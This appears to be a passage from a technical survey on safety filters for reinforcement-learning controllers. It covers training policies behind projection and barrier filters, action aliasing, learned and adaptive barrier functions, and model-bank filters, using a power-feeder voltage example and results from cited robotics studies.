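The ordinary learned barrier was hardly better than no filter, at least from these difficult starting states. The unrestricted network in the last row should be able to represent the safe set more accurately than the quadratic version, yet it did worse. He and colleagues explain that its constraint was harder to solve and the solver sometimes returned poor solutions. The simpler network was faster and safer in this test, but the plant was small and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

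The weak point of the theory is Δ, because testing the network at many points gives only the largest error at those points, and the error may be larger between them. A designer who knows how quickly the error can change can bound the error between the points. Suppose the test voltages are 0.002 apart, the largest error found is 0.001, and the error changes by at most 0.5 for each unit of voltage. Every voltage is within 0.001 of a test point, so the error can be at most 0.0015 anywhere. The test points have to cover commands as well as states, so their number becomes unmanageable even sooner than in a stability check. For a plant with two state variables and one command, He and colleagues began with 64,000 samples. A statistical estimate of Δ needs fewer samples, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate.

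Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues are careful to separate the exact filter from its approximation. Their barrier applies the gauge function to the state instead of the command:

h(x) = 1 − γ_Ω(x),

where Ω is a safe set that the designer has computed in advance. On the one-bus feeder, γ_Ω is |e|/0.05, so a deviation of 0.03 gives h = 0.4. For more complicated sets, calculating γ_Ω is an optimisation problem of its own, and they train a network to approximate it when time is short. If the error is never more than ε, the plant ends up in a slightly enlarged version of Ω instead of staying strictly inside it. With ε = 0.02, the feeder's voltage could reach 0.051. They give the hard guarantee only for the exact version.

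In a simulation of a car whose filter had to keep it within 0.3 metres of its path, the exact filter took 5.95 milliseconds per step. The approximation, a network trained on a million samples, was only slightly faster at 5.47 milliseconds, because the filter had to evaluate it for 128 possible steering commands. A single evaluation was 128 times as fast as the exact calculation, so parallel hardware could save much more time. The network's running time is also constant, whereas an iterative solver may occasionally take longer. The motor drive used the exact lookup, so its success on real hardware is not evidence that the learned version works.

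If the exact constraints are known and only the solver is too slow, a final check can restore the hard guarantee. Suppose a network that replaces the solver outputs 0.11 at e = 0.03. The check predicts a voltage of 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.052 and rejects the command. The filter can then send a command from a trusted controller, such as −0.12 from u = −4e, or it can move from −0.12 towards 0.11 and stop at the last safe point, 0.1. With linear constraints, finding that point takes one division per constraint and no solver, much like the gauge map. The result may be further from the nominal command than the true projection is, so the network's error can reduce performance but does not affect safety.

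The trusted command has to be safe at every state where the filter might need it, so the designer still has to compute a safe set in advance. If the check uses a learned grid model, the filter also needs a margin for that model's errors. For example, a network that predicts voltages 0.001 too low will approve a command that takes the bus to 0.051.

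## What happens when a policy is trained behind a filter?

Tabas and Zhang have to train their network with the gauge map in place because the map changes every command. A projection filter leaves safe commands unchanged, so engineers can either train the policy without the filter and add it for operation, or use it during training as well.

Training without the filter is quicker, but the policy will try unsafe commands, so it needs a simulator or a plant that can survive mistakes. The policy also isn't exposed to the filter's corrections until it is in operation. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The maximum score for staying close to the path was 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a policy that followed the path exactly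 would repeatedly trigger the filter. A policy trained without the filter scored 222 when run alone and 200 with a predictive filter added, while a policy trained behind the filter scored 214 with it.

The difference in safety during training was much larger. The policy trained alone violated a limit in 83% of its training steps, compared with 0.22% for the policy trained behind the filter. The filter still allowed these few violations because it used slack variables.

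Filtering made each training step take about five times as long, but the policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200. Reaching that score in simulation therefore took about twice as much computing time. The saving in steps would matter more on a real drone, where steps run in real time and a crash can end the experiment.

The best reason to train behind a filter is safety during training, because a simple penalty can achieve most of the improvement in final performance. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policy without the filter but subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every violation, it scored 210 when run with the filter. On a real drone, where the maximum score was 375, a policy trained with a violation penalty scored 312, one trained behind the filter scored 316, and one trained with neither scored 264. In simulation, however, the policy with the 0.1 penalty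 still violated a limit in 67% of its training steps.

### Does filtering limit what a policy can learn?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the right filter, a policy trained behind it can eventually do as well as the best policy that is always safe. Many researchers have worried that filtering interferes with learning and leaves the policy permanently worse than it could be, because the policy never experiences what lies beyond the limits.

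The right filter is the "perfect" or least-restrictive filter, which Oh and colleagues define by two properties. Let φ(x, u) be the command that the filter sends when the plant is in state x and the nominal command is u. A command is safe if every state it could lead to is in the largest safe set. At every state in that set,

- φ(x, u) is safe for every nominal command u, and
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe.

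On the one-bus feeder, projection with a barrier rate of 1 is a perfect filter. At e = 0.03, it passes every command from −0.4 to 0.1 and replaces a command of 0.3 with 0.1. With a barrier rate of 0.5, the filter is safe but not perfect, because it also changes some harmless commands.

In reinforcement learning theory, a policy acts in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, commands, the probability of each next state and the reward for each command. A discount factor β < 1 makes later rewards count less. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the plant. In this filtered process, the policy may send any command u, but the next state and the reward are those for the filter's output, φ(x, u).

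Their theorem has three parts. The plant stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary processes of this kind, with bounded rewards and fixed rules, also converges on the filtered process. Finally, if a policy's total reward in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then running that policy through the same filter gives a total reward within ε of the best safe policy's.

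The safety claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. Convergence follows because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed rules, although the algorithm still has to explore it sufficiently. For the claim about performance, let J(x) be the highest total reward that a safe policy can expect from state x. It satisfies

J(x) = max over safe u of [r(x, u) + β·E J(x′)],

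where r is the reward, x′ is the next state and E denotes the average over the possible next states. In the filtered process, the corresponding equation is

J(x) = max over all u of [r(x, φ(x, u)) + β·E J(x′)],

where x′ is now the state that follows φ(x, u). As u runs through all commands, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter never sends an unsafe command and passes every safe one. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of outcomes. Because β is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both processes. At e = 0.03 on the feeder, commands such as 0.3 and 5 are available in the filtered process, but they only duplicate the effect of 0.1.

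The theorem describes where learning ends up, without saying how long it takes to get there.

### Two tasks for a simulated robot

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the goal task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the circle task, it had to drive around a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. They trained each method with five random seeds and compared violations after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

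The study used two filters, both built on a fallback policy trained to avoid collisions. The rollout-based filter is a form of model predictive shielding. It simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and uses a near-standstill as the terminal safe set. The value-based filter relies on a network's estimate of whether the robot is safe instead of a simulation.

The rollout-based filter prevented all violations in both tasks with every seed. The value-based filter allowed some because its network was only approximately right, but it allowed fewer than either of two methods without a filter. The first was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with each run ending at the first violation. The second was constrained policy optimization, which limits the average cost of violations.

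On the goal task, both filtered policies performed as well as the standard algorithm. On the circle task, the policy behind the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with the highest reward. Driving faster around the circle makes the robot more likely to hit the wall, so the filter probably prevented many useless attempts. The shortest route to the goal often avoids every obstacle anyway, which would explain why filtering sped up learning less on the goal task.

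The absence of violations applies only to the task policy's training. The fallback had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for the goal task. Its rollouts also ran in simulation, while a filter on a real robot would have to predict the robot's motion with an imperfect model. The experiments support filtering as a practical method, but they don't test the theorem exactly because neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense.

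### When the assumptions fail

The theorem requires a filter that permits the largest safe set, and such a filter is rarely available for a plant with more than about six state variables. The same proof works for a smaller safe set, but it guarantees only the best policy that the filter allows. Suppose the reward on the feeder is highest at e = 0.045, and the voltage starts at e = 0.03. With a barrier rate of 1, a command of 0.075 reaches 0.045 in one step. With a rate of 0.5, the voltage can rise only to 0.04 in the first step, so every policy needs a second step to reach 0.045, however long it is trained.

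The loss can be far greater on a complicated plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested a backup filter on a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for staying upright and for hopping forward. The simple linear backup controller could guarantee safety only in a small region. The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learned policy contributed nothing because the filter overrode it at every step.

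Training must also start from safe states. If the bus with the weak inverter is at 0.03 when the sun comes out, the policy cannot avoid a violation, and the learning algorithm gains little from the attempt. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoid such starts by drawing random states until the predictive filter can find a safe plan from one. This made learning considerably faster in their tests and, combined with filtering, reduced violations further.

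The convergence proof assumes that the filter stays the same throughout training. If an engineer changes the barrier rate partway through, the same nominal command can lead to a different voltage. The algorithm's stored experience then no longer matches the filtered plant, and the proof does not apply. Changing the barrier rate does not make training unsafe, but tightening a limit can. If the upper limit drops from 0.05 to 0.04 while the bus is at 0.045, the bus is then outside the safe set.

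### Many commands with one effect

Even a perfect filter can make learning harder, because many nominal commands lead to the same executed command. On the feeder at e = 0.03, nominal commands of 0.1, 0.3 and 5 all result in 0.1, so they earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

It is a problem for actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward that follows from a command in a given state. The algorithm adjusts the policy in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Suppose the reward is highest at e = 0, so the best command at e = 0.03 is −0.15, but the policy currently sends 0.3. Reducing this to 0.29 doesn't change the reward, because the filter still sends 0.1. The algorithm may therefore leave the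 policy where it is instead of moving it towards −0.15.

The effect on the calculation depends on where the designer puts the filter. If the filter is part of the plant, as in the theorem, the critic evaluates nominal commands. An accurate critic gives every command above 0.1 the same value, so its slope there is zero.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed commands, and its slope at 0.1 correctly indicates that a lower command would be better. To update the network, the algorithm multiplies this slope by the slope of the projection, which is 1 for nominal commands between −0.4 and 0.1 and zero outside that range. The product is therefore zero again when the nominal command is outside the range.

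With several commands, only the directions that the filter corrects lose their slope. If two inverters have limits of 0.2 and 0.4, the filter changes a nominal command of (0.5, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.1). The algorithm can still improve the second command, but it gets no information about the first. When the filter cuts both commands, the algorithm gets no information about either.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same wherever the designer puts the filter. In their experiments, though, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy than when it was outside it. The slope of a projection is always exactly zero in the corrected direction, whereas the inevitable errors of a learned critic can leave a slope that happens to help. Policies that choose commands at random around an average suffer less from the zero slope, because some of their commands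 fall within the permitted range and give the algorithm data from there. For one common family of algorithms with random policies, the two arrangements produce identical updates.

### Leaning on the filter

Because of aliasing, a policy can also be optimal behind its filter but useless without it. If 0.1 is the best safe command at e = 0.03, a policy that sends 5 earns the maximum reward, because the filter cuts the command to 0.1. Without the filter, e reaches 1.03 in the model, which means the voltage is about twice its nominal value.

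Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found this kind of reliance in their quadrotor. During training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to a chosen weight times the squared size of the filter's correction. The table compares the finished policies' average scores with and without the filter.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter | Training steps with a violation |
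|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Alone, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Behind the filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Behind the filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Behind the filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Behind the filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

The policy that scored best with the filter performed far worse without it. A correction weight of 10 made the average score the same with and without the filter, but lowered it by about 3 points. Every policy in the table still violated some limits without the filter, so a good score alone does not mean that a policy has learned to be safe.

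### Giving the policy a reason to change

Correction penalties also help with aliasing. On the feeder, a nominal command of 0.3 requires a correction of 0.2, and with a weight of 1 the penalty is 0.04. Lowering the command to 0.29 reduces the penalty to 0.0361. The penalty therefore favors a smaller nominal command, even though the executed command and the ordinary reward have not changed.

In principle, such a penalty does not lower the best achievable reward. For any policy that relies on corrections, another policy could send the corrected commands itself and earn the same reward without the penalty. In practice, policies usually add random noise to their commands during training to explore. If a policy's command is exactly 0.1 before noise is added, the noisy command will exceed the limit about half the time, so a heavy penalty pushes the policy away from the limit even when the best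 command is at the limit. This is a likely reason for the lower score at a weight of 100.

When the filter is part of the policy, the critic never evaluates the nominal command, so a penalty in the reward doesn't affect the network in the same way. Designers often add the distance between the nominal and executed commands directly to the quantity that the policy minimises. In an example from Markgraf and colleagues, this moved the command only to the edge of the safe set, although the best command was further inside, because the penalty's effect on the command falls to zero at the edge. They propose training a second critic to estimate the total future penalty from a nominal command. With improvements of this kind, putting the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the other arrangement in a range of tasks.

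Designers must also decide which command to record. An algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own behaviour must record the nominal command, because its update makes that command more or less likely. An algorithm that can learn from other controllers' data may instead record the executed command, as if an expert had chosen it. The algorithm then attributes the result to the command that caused it, but learns nothing about the nominal commands that the filter rejected.

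A model of the plant must be learned from the executed command. Suppose the policy sends 0.3 at e = 0.03, the filter changes it to 0.1, and e rises by 0.02. A program that recorded 0.3 would estimate the gain as 0.02/0.3, or about 0.067, when it is 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. A filter that used the low estimate would later pass a command of 0.3 at the same voltage, which would take e to 0.09.

Differentiable filter layers let the designer train the policy and the filter as a single network, so training accounts for how each correction affects later steps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare two such layers in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*. One solves the usual quadratic program (QP) and calculates how its solution changes with the nominal command. The other uses the gauge map, which they extend to nonlinear plants by measuring commands from the centre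 of the safe set instead of from a trusted linear controller's command. The gauge map avoids aliasing because each network output leads to a different safe command.

They tested both on a simulated car with a desired speed of 30 metres per second, following another car travelling at 16. The filter required a following distance of at least 1.8 seconds. A policy trained alone was unsafe and had a penalty of 640 for deviating from the desired speed and using the accelerator and brakes. Adding a QP filter afterwards made it safe but raised the penalty to 818. Training through the QP layer reduced the penalty to 258, and training through the gauge map gave 271. A predictive controller achieved 269 but took about nine times as long to run as the policy with the QP layer.

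Each pass through the data also took 8 to 11 seconds when training through the layers, compared with 0.03 seconds for the policy alone. The costs are averages over only five starting states, but the gap between 818 and 258 is large. Despite its vanishing slopes, the QP layer did slightly better than the gauge map, so aliasing does not always matter much. The training method also used the known equations of the cars, an advantage reinforcement learning often lacks.

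### Can the filter be removed after training?

Oh and colleagues' theorem covers the policy and its filter only as a pair, and their rule is to keep the same filter during operation. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead train a policy behind a barrier filter so that it learns to behave safely, and then remove the filter. They work with humanoid robots, whose limited computing power and noisy state estimates make it difficult to run a filter during operation.

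Their training combines the filter with a penalty on the nominal command. Using the terms of the barrier constraint a·u ≥ b, the penalty adds

min(a·u_nom − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_nom − u‖²/σ²) − 1

to the reward, where u is the executed command and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the correction. The first part measures how far the nominal command violates the barrier condition, and the exponential part takes up to 1 more from the reward as the correction grows. Both parts are zero for a safe command. The filter has only one constraint, so it can use the projection formula without a solver, which makes it practical to train in 4,096 simulations at once.

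They tested the policies in 1,000 random simulated environments where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without its filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty kept most of its safe behaviour without the filter, but its failure rate still rose from 1.0% to 7.3%.

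The penalty accounts for nearly all of this success, since the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is too small to mean much. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust, because when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion and tested without a filter, the combined method succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone.

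They also transferred policies from simulation to a real Unitree G1 humanoid. With no filter running, the robot walked around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the method, it caught its foot on these stairs and stumbled.

These results are consistent with the theorem, because *CBF-RL* gives no guarantee for the policy once the filter is removed. Removing the filter may be reasonable on a robot that cannot run one reliably and can survive an occasional fall. On a feeder, a projection takes milliseconds and the controller has seconds to spare, so there is little reason to accept the extra failures. The penalty is still worth using there, because a policy that rarely needs correction will do less damage if the filter ever stops working.

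### Learning the model, the filter and the policy together

All these methods start with a filter or enough knowledge of the plant to build one. Dyna-SAuR, introduced in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), starts with only some initial data from the plant and a definition of failure. It learns a model, a filter and a policy in repeated rounds.

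Each round begins by training several networks to predict the plant's next state. Where their predictions disagree, there is too little data to trust them. The method then trains a filter entirely inside this learned model. The filter is a policy that outputs a constraint, a·u ≥ b, on the control policy's actions. It receives a reward for each step in which the plant stays safe and in a region where the networks agree, and a large penalty if either condition fails. A smaller penalty for strict constraints discourages the filter from restricting the control policy more than necessary.

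The control policy then trains behind this filter, both in the model and on the plant, while the filter stays fixed. Its experience near the edge of the known region improves the model there, so the next filter can allow more. On the feeder, data from voltages between −0.02 and 0.02 might give a first filter that keeps e roughly in that range, and later rounds could widen the range towards the real limits of ±0.05. Eisele and colleagues train both the filter and the policy from scratch in every round, so neither keeps behaviour learned in an earlier one. Each policy therefore learns in a process with fixed rules, as the convergence claim requires, even though the filter changes between rounds.

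The method trains the control policy on stored nominal commands, with a penalty for corrections, and trains the model on stored executed commands. This avoids the false gain in the feeder example.

In simulations with ten random seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. On a cart that had to balance a pole and drive to a goal, it failed at most once per run and performed better than the other safe methods. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it performed as well as the best of these methods but soon stopped improving because the known region expanded slowly. A similar method without safety measures earned more reward on both tasks. The failure counts leave out the initial data, which must be collected before any filter exists. There is also no proof that the learned filter is safe on the real plant.

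Goodall and Belardinelli also learn the model during training, but their policy practises unfiltered inside that model, where mistakes are harmless. The filter protects only the real plant. This avoids aliasing, because the policy sees the effect of every command it tries. However, the policy never learns to work with the filter, and it was still unsafe by itself at the end of training. The filter also allowed some violations early on, before the model was accurate, but none in the final tests on any of the ten tasks. Unlike Dyna-SAuR, the method needs a trusted backup controller and a known safe region from the start.

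Both methods stop learning before normal operation begins. If the plant changes after that, the filter has to adapt while a policy trained behind the filter's old settings still controls the plant.

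## How can a filter be tuned while the system runs?

Suppose the utility reroutes the line and the one-bus feeder's gain doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while the filter still uses 0.2. At e = 0.03, a filter with a barrier rate of 1 allows a command of 0.1, which now takes e to 0.07, past the limit of 0.05. With a barrier rate of 0.5, the filter allows a command of only 0.05, which takes e exactly to the limit.

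Let x be the true gain, x̂ the gain that the filter assumes and h the remaining margin. When the policy pushes the voltage up, the largest command that the filter allows is γh/x̂. That command uses up x·γh/x̂ of the margin, so

h(t+1) = (1 − γ·x/x̂)·h(t).

The margin stays nonnegative only if the barrier rate γ times the ratio of true to assumed gain, x/x̂, is at most 1. If the true gain were 0.3, the filter could use any rate up to about 0.67.

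An engineer can therefore restore safety by halving the barrier rate or by doubling the assumed gain. On this bus the two changes have the same effect because the largest command depends only on γ/x̂, but in general they differ. A lower rate does not help when the prediction is wrong by a fixed amount, because a smaller command does not reduce that error. A high assumed gain can be dangerous when the filter has to push the voltage back. Suppose e is 0.04 and the filter correctly predicts that sunshine will add 0.02 in the next second. With an assumed gain of 0.4 and a rate of 1, it sends −0.025. If the true gain is 0.2, this command lowers e by only 0.005, and e ends at 0.055.

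A filter has two things to tune, its model and how conservative it is. Adaptive barrier functions, error-based buffers and banks of candidate models mainly deal with errors in the model. Learned barrier rates and adaptive conformal filtering change how conservative the filter is.

### Adaptive barrier functions

Taylor and Ames introduced adaptive barrier functions in 2020. Mirtaba and Cohen (2026), in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*, restate the method for plants in which unknown constants θ add to the effect of the command. The filter keeps an estimate θ̂ and updates it by

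dθ̂/dt = −Γψ(x),

where ψ is the amount that one unit of θ adds to the rate of change of h, and Γ sets the speed of learning.

On the feeder, θ could be the steady rate at which sunshine raises the voltage, so that e changes at the rate 0.2u + θ. One unit of θ lowers the margin by one unit per second, so ψ = −1 and the estimate of θ rises at the constant speed Γ. Because the update law doesn't use any measured error, the estimate rises whether or not the sun is shining. This makes the filter steadily more conservative, and the estimate doesn't converge to the true value.

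This is enough for a proof. Define a combined margin that subtracts a penalty for the error in the estimate:

hₐ = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2Γ).

The true margin h changes at the rate −0.2u − θ. As θ̂ rises, the penalty term contributes θ − θ̂ to the rate of hₐ. The unknown θ cancels, so hₐ changes at the rate −0.2u − θ̂, which the filter can calculate. If the filter keeps this rate at zero or above, hₐ never falls, and h is always at least as large as hₐ.

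The proof works only if hₐ is nonnegative at the start. Suppose e starts at 0.03, the true drift is 0.01 per second and the first estimate is zero. The condition is then 0.02 ≥ 0.01²/(2Γ), so the learning speed Γ must be at least 0.0025. At that value, the estimate reaches 0.01 after four seconds. If the filter makes the smallest correction allowed, e rises by 0.02 in that time and stops at the limit of 0.05. With half that learning speed, e would rise to 0.07 before the estimate reached the true drift.

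The original condition is also very restrictive, because the estimated margin may never shrink, even in the middle of the band. In 2021, Lopez, Slotine and How published a robust version that relaxes it. Their filter needs a bound ϑ on the size of the estimation error, and requires

estimated dh/dt ≥ −α·(h − ϑ²/(2Γ))

for a single unknown. The margin may now shrink until it reaches the buffer ϑ²/(2Γ). With ϑ = 0.01 and Γ = 0.0025, the buffer is 0.02, so the filter guides the voltage to stay below 0.03. If measurements narrow the error bound to 0.005, the buffer falls to 0.005 and the usable band extends to 0.045. One way to narrow the bound is set-membership identification, which discards every parameter value that contradicts the measurements.

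Both versions still need fast learning (a large Γ) when the first guess is poor or the plant starts near a limit. Control engineers avoid fast learning because it amplifies measurement noise, saturates motors and can cause oscillations.

### Smoother estimates and faster learning near the limit

Mirtaba and Cohen use a high-order tuner, which splits the estimate in two:

dν/dt = −Γψ(x), dθ̂/dt = βΓ(ν − θ̂).

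The intermediate estimate ν adapts quickly, and the filter uses only θ̂, a smoothed version of ν. A smaller β gives more smoothing. Because θ̂ lags behind ν, the barrier condition needs an extra margin of (2/β)‖ψ‖², and β must be at least α/Γ.

On the feeder with α = 0.5 and Γ = 0.0025, the smallest permitted β is 200. This value smooths the estimate over about two seconds but widens the buffer from 0.02 to 0.04, which is most of the distance to the limit. With β = 1,000, the smoothing takes 0.4 seconds and the buffer is only 0.024. Heavier smoothing therefore makes learning less jerky but enlarges the buffer, and on this bus the smoother learning does not justify the larger buffer.

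The trade-off was better in Mirtaba and Cohen's simulation of an object with two unknown force coefficients. The object's target moved between −1.5 and 1.5, but its position had to stay between −1 and 1. The starting condition required Γ to be at least 228, and the simulation used 250. Both the robust version and the high-order tuner kept the object within its limits, but the tuner gave smoother commands and used less effort. This was a single ten-second run without a real machine's noise or delays.

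A composite method learns from measured errors as well. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, starts from a single energy function,

−ln(h/(1 + h)) + κV + ½(θ̂ − θ)ᵀΓ⁻¹(θ̂ − θ),

where V is a Lyapunov function and κ is a weight. The first term becomes infinite as the margin approaches zero. The update law that keeps this energy under control is

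dθ̂/dt = Γ·(κφᵀ − ψᵀ/(h(1 + h)) + c·Fᵀr),

and a further rule keeps θ̂ within its known bounds. Here φ does for V what ψ does for h, F describes how the parameters affect the plant, and r is the measured rate of change of the state minus the predicted one. The last term pulls the estimate towards the truth, with a weight c. The middle term makes the filter more pessimistic, and does so faster near a limit. On the feeder, it is about five times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.05.

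Kamaldar proves safety by showing that the energy can grow only by a finite amount in any finite time. The energy would be infinite at the limit, so the plant never reaches it. The estimates do not have to converge, and the starting margin only has to be positive. But the proof assumes continuous time, and on a feeder with one-second steps, a single command could carry the voltage across the limit before the middle term had any effect.

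Kamaldar tested the method on a simulated car with unknown drag that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car. A filter that allowed for the worst possible drag kept the car an average of 6.27 metres farther back than required. The adaptive filter averaged 0.53 metres and came within 0.17 metres of the limit without crossing it. Its estimates never converged to the true drag coefficients, because the car's speed varied too little to separate them. In a second simulation, a robot drove around a round obstacle in an unknown wind. The curved path revealed both components of the wind, so the estimates converged, and the robot arrived in 7.42 seconds instead of 8.40.

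The proof that a safe command always exists assumes no limit on the size of commands. Kamaldar limited the wheel force in the car simulation, so the theory doesn't cover the method's success there.

### Buffers that shrink with the tracking error

These update laws assume that the effect of the command is known, so they do not apply to the rerouted feeder, where the gain has changed. Mirtaba and Cohen avoid this problem for robot arms, whose unknown masses affect how strongly each motor accelerates the arm. Their filter computes a safe velocity, and an adaptive controller makes the arm follow it.

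Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, also make the plant follow something safe. A computer simulates an ideal copy of the plant, called the reference model, and an adaptive controller steers the real plant towards it. Let d be the gap between the plant's state and the copy's. If only the added constants θ are unknown, the estimate follows

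dθ̂/dt = −c·FᵀBᵀP·d,

within known bounds, where B describes how the command enters and P comes from a Lyapunov function for the copy.

The filter acts on the copy's command and adds a buffer to its barrier condition. When the command affects the margin directly, the buffer is

Δ = max{0, (dᵀW₁d + 2Ψ‖FᵀBᵀW₀d‖)/(2h_m)},

where h_m is the copy's margin, Ψ is the largest possible error in θ̂, and the designer computes the matrices W₀ and W₁ from the barrier and the copy's equations. The buffer keeps the copy's margin at least as large as the difference between the two margins. If the simulated bus is at 0.03, for example, its margin is 0.02, and the real bus can be up to 0.02 higher without crossing the limit.

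As the real plant comes to match the copy, the buffer shrinks to a constant that the designer can make as small as desired, even if the parameter estimates are still wrong. This is an advantage over the robust adaptive filter, whose buffer shrinks only when data rule out some of the possible parameters.

If the gain is also unknown, the controller divides its command by an estimated gain λ̂, which follows

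dλ̂/dt = c·u·BᵀP·d

for a single command. If the real bus moves further than the simulated one in the direction of the command, the estimate rises. If it moves less far, the estimate falls. If the command is zero, the estimate stays where it is.

The shrinking buffer no longer works in this case, because a command that keeps the real bus safe may be unsafe for the copy. Fisher and colleagues protect the real plant and adjust how much uncertainty the filter accounts for. Far from the limit, the filter assumes that the plant already behaves like the copy. Close to the limit, it allows for every gain in a known range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. In between, it blends the two conditions. This blending zone is wide when the gap d is large and narrows as the gap closes. If the zone were thin while the gap was large, the command could jitter as the plant moved in and out of it. The filter is still a quadratic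 program (QP), but it has 2ᵐ − 1 constraints for m commands, or 1,023 for ten inverters.

### Choosing among thousands of models

A filter can also avoid continuous estimation by keeping a list of possible models and using those that best explain the latest measurements. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, call this a look-back adaptive control barrier function. At every step, the filter asks each model what it would have predicted from the previous state and command, and squares the error. It then adds up each model's errors over the last W steps:

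E(t) = E(t−1) + new error − error from W steps ago.

The filter keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest. Of the commands that satisfy the barrier condition for all of these models, it chooses the one closest to the nominal command. When η = 0, the filter uses only the best model, but when η is large enough, it uses the whole list and becomes an ordinary robust filter.

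Suppose the feeder's list contains models with gains of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a command of 0.05 raises e by 0.02. The models predicted rises of 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02. The model with a gain of 0.4 fits best, and a tolerance of 0.00005 also keeps the one with a gain of 0.3. The next upward command has to be safe for both, so the model with a gain of 0.4 limits its size.

The safety proof requires the filter to keep at least one model that is no more optimistic than the real plant for any permitted command. If the true gain is 0.35, for example, a gain of 0.4 is cautious for commands that raise the voltage but optimistic for commands that lower it, so a suitable model would also need some assumed upward drift. The filter also cannot determine how large η must be to keep such a model, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose η by experiment.

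The test of the method used a simulated quadrotor that had to descend through five gates. The wind reversed abruptly three times during the descent, and the quadrotor carried an unknown load that raised its mass by 30%. The filter had 11,341 models, none with the exact wind, drag and load, and used the last five steps, or a tenth of a second, of data. The table gives the results as shares of 26 random starts.

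| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Look-back selection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive barrier | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive control with a barrier | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer with a barrier | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or load | 46% | 0% | 0% |

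The worst-case filter was safe only because it flew the quadrotor out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours look-back selection, because its models included the load's effect on the rotors, while the three adaptive methods it was compared with estimated only an added force. Every collision by one of those three methods came after its filter found no command that satisfied the constraints and the program applied the unfiltered command instead. A better fallback might have prevented some of these collisions.

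As intended, raising the tolerance η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres in flights over varied courses.

The hardware tests are more convincing. A small drone whose adaptive filter used 250,000 models flew past an obstacle eight times while a fan blew it sideways. The drone stayed within its limits every time, but when the same filter used a fixed model, it violated them in six of eight flights. The adaptive filter also kept the drone safe while a load swung from it on a rope and after the experimenters cut the rope in flight. Checking so many models takes little time because a computer can evaluate them in parallel. The 11,341 models in the simulation took just under a millisecond.

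### Letting a network choose the barrier rate

A learned rule can adjust the filter's caution instead of its model. Zhao and colleagues trained a network alongside their controller to set a barrier rate for each state, and Kamaldar cites work by Chriat and colleagues that used reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. Changing the rate does not weaken the limit if the model is right, but the network may set a rate at which no permitted command satisfies the filter's condition.

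Wabersich and colleagues avoid this in their set-based filter for the motor drive. Their plant is linear, and their safe set Ω is convex and contains the origin. Suppose the state is 60% of the way from the origin to the edge of Ω. Some permitted command keeps the plant in Ω when it starts from the edge point in the same direction. Because the plant is linear, applying 60% of that command from the current state keeps the plant inside a copy of Ω shrunk to 60%. So there is always a command that does not reduce the margin, and every rate above 0 and up to 1 is feasible. On the feeder without disturbances, that command is zero.

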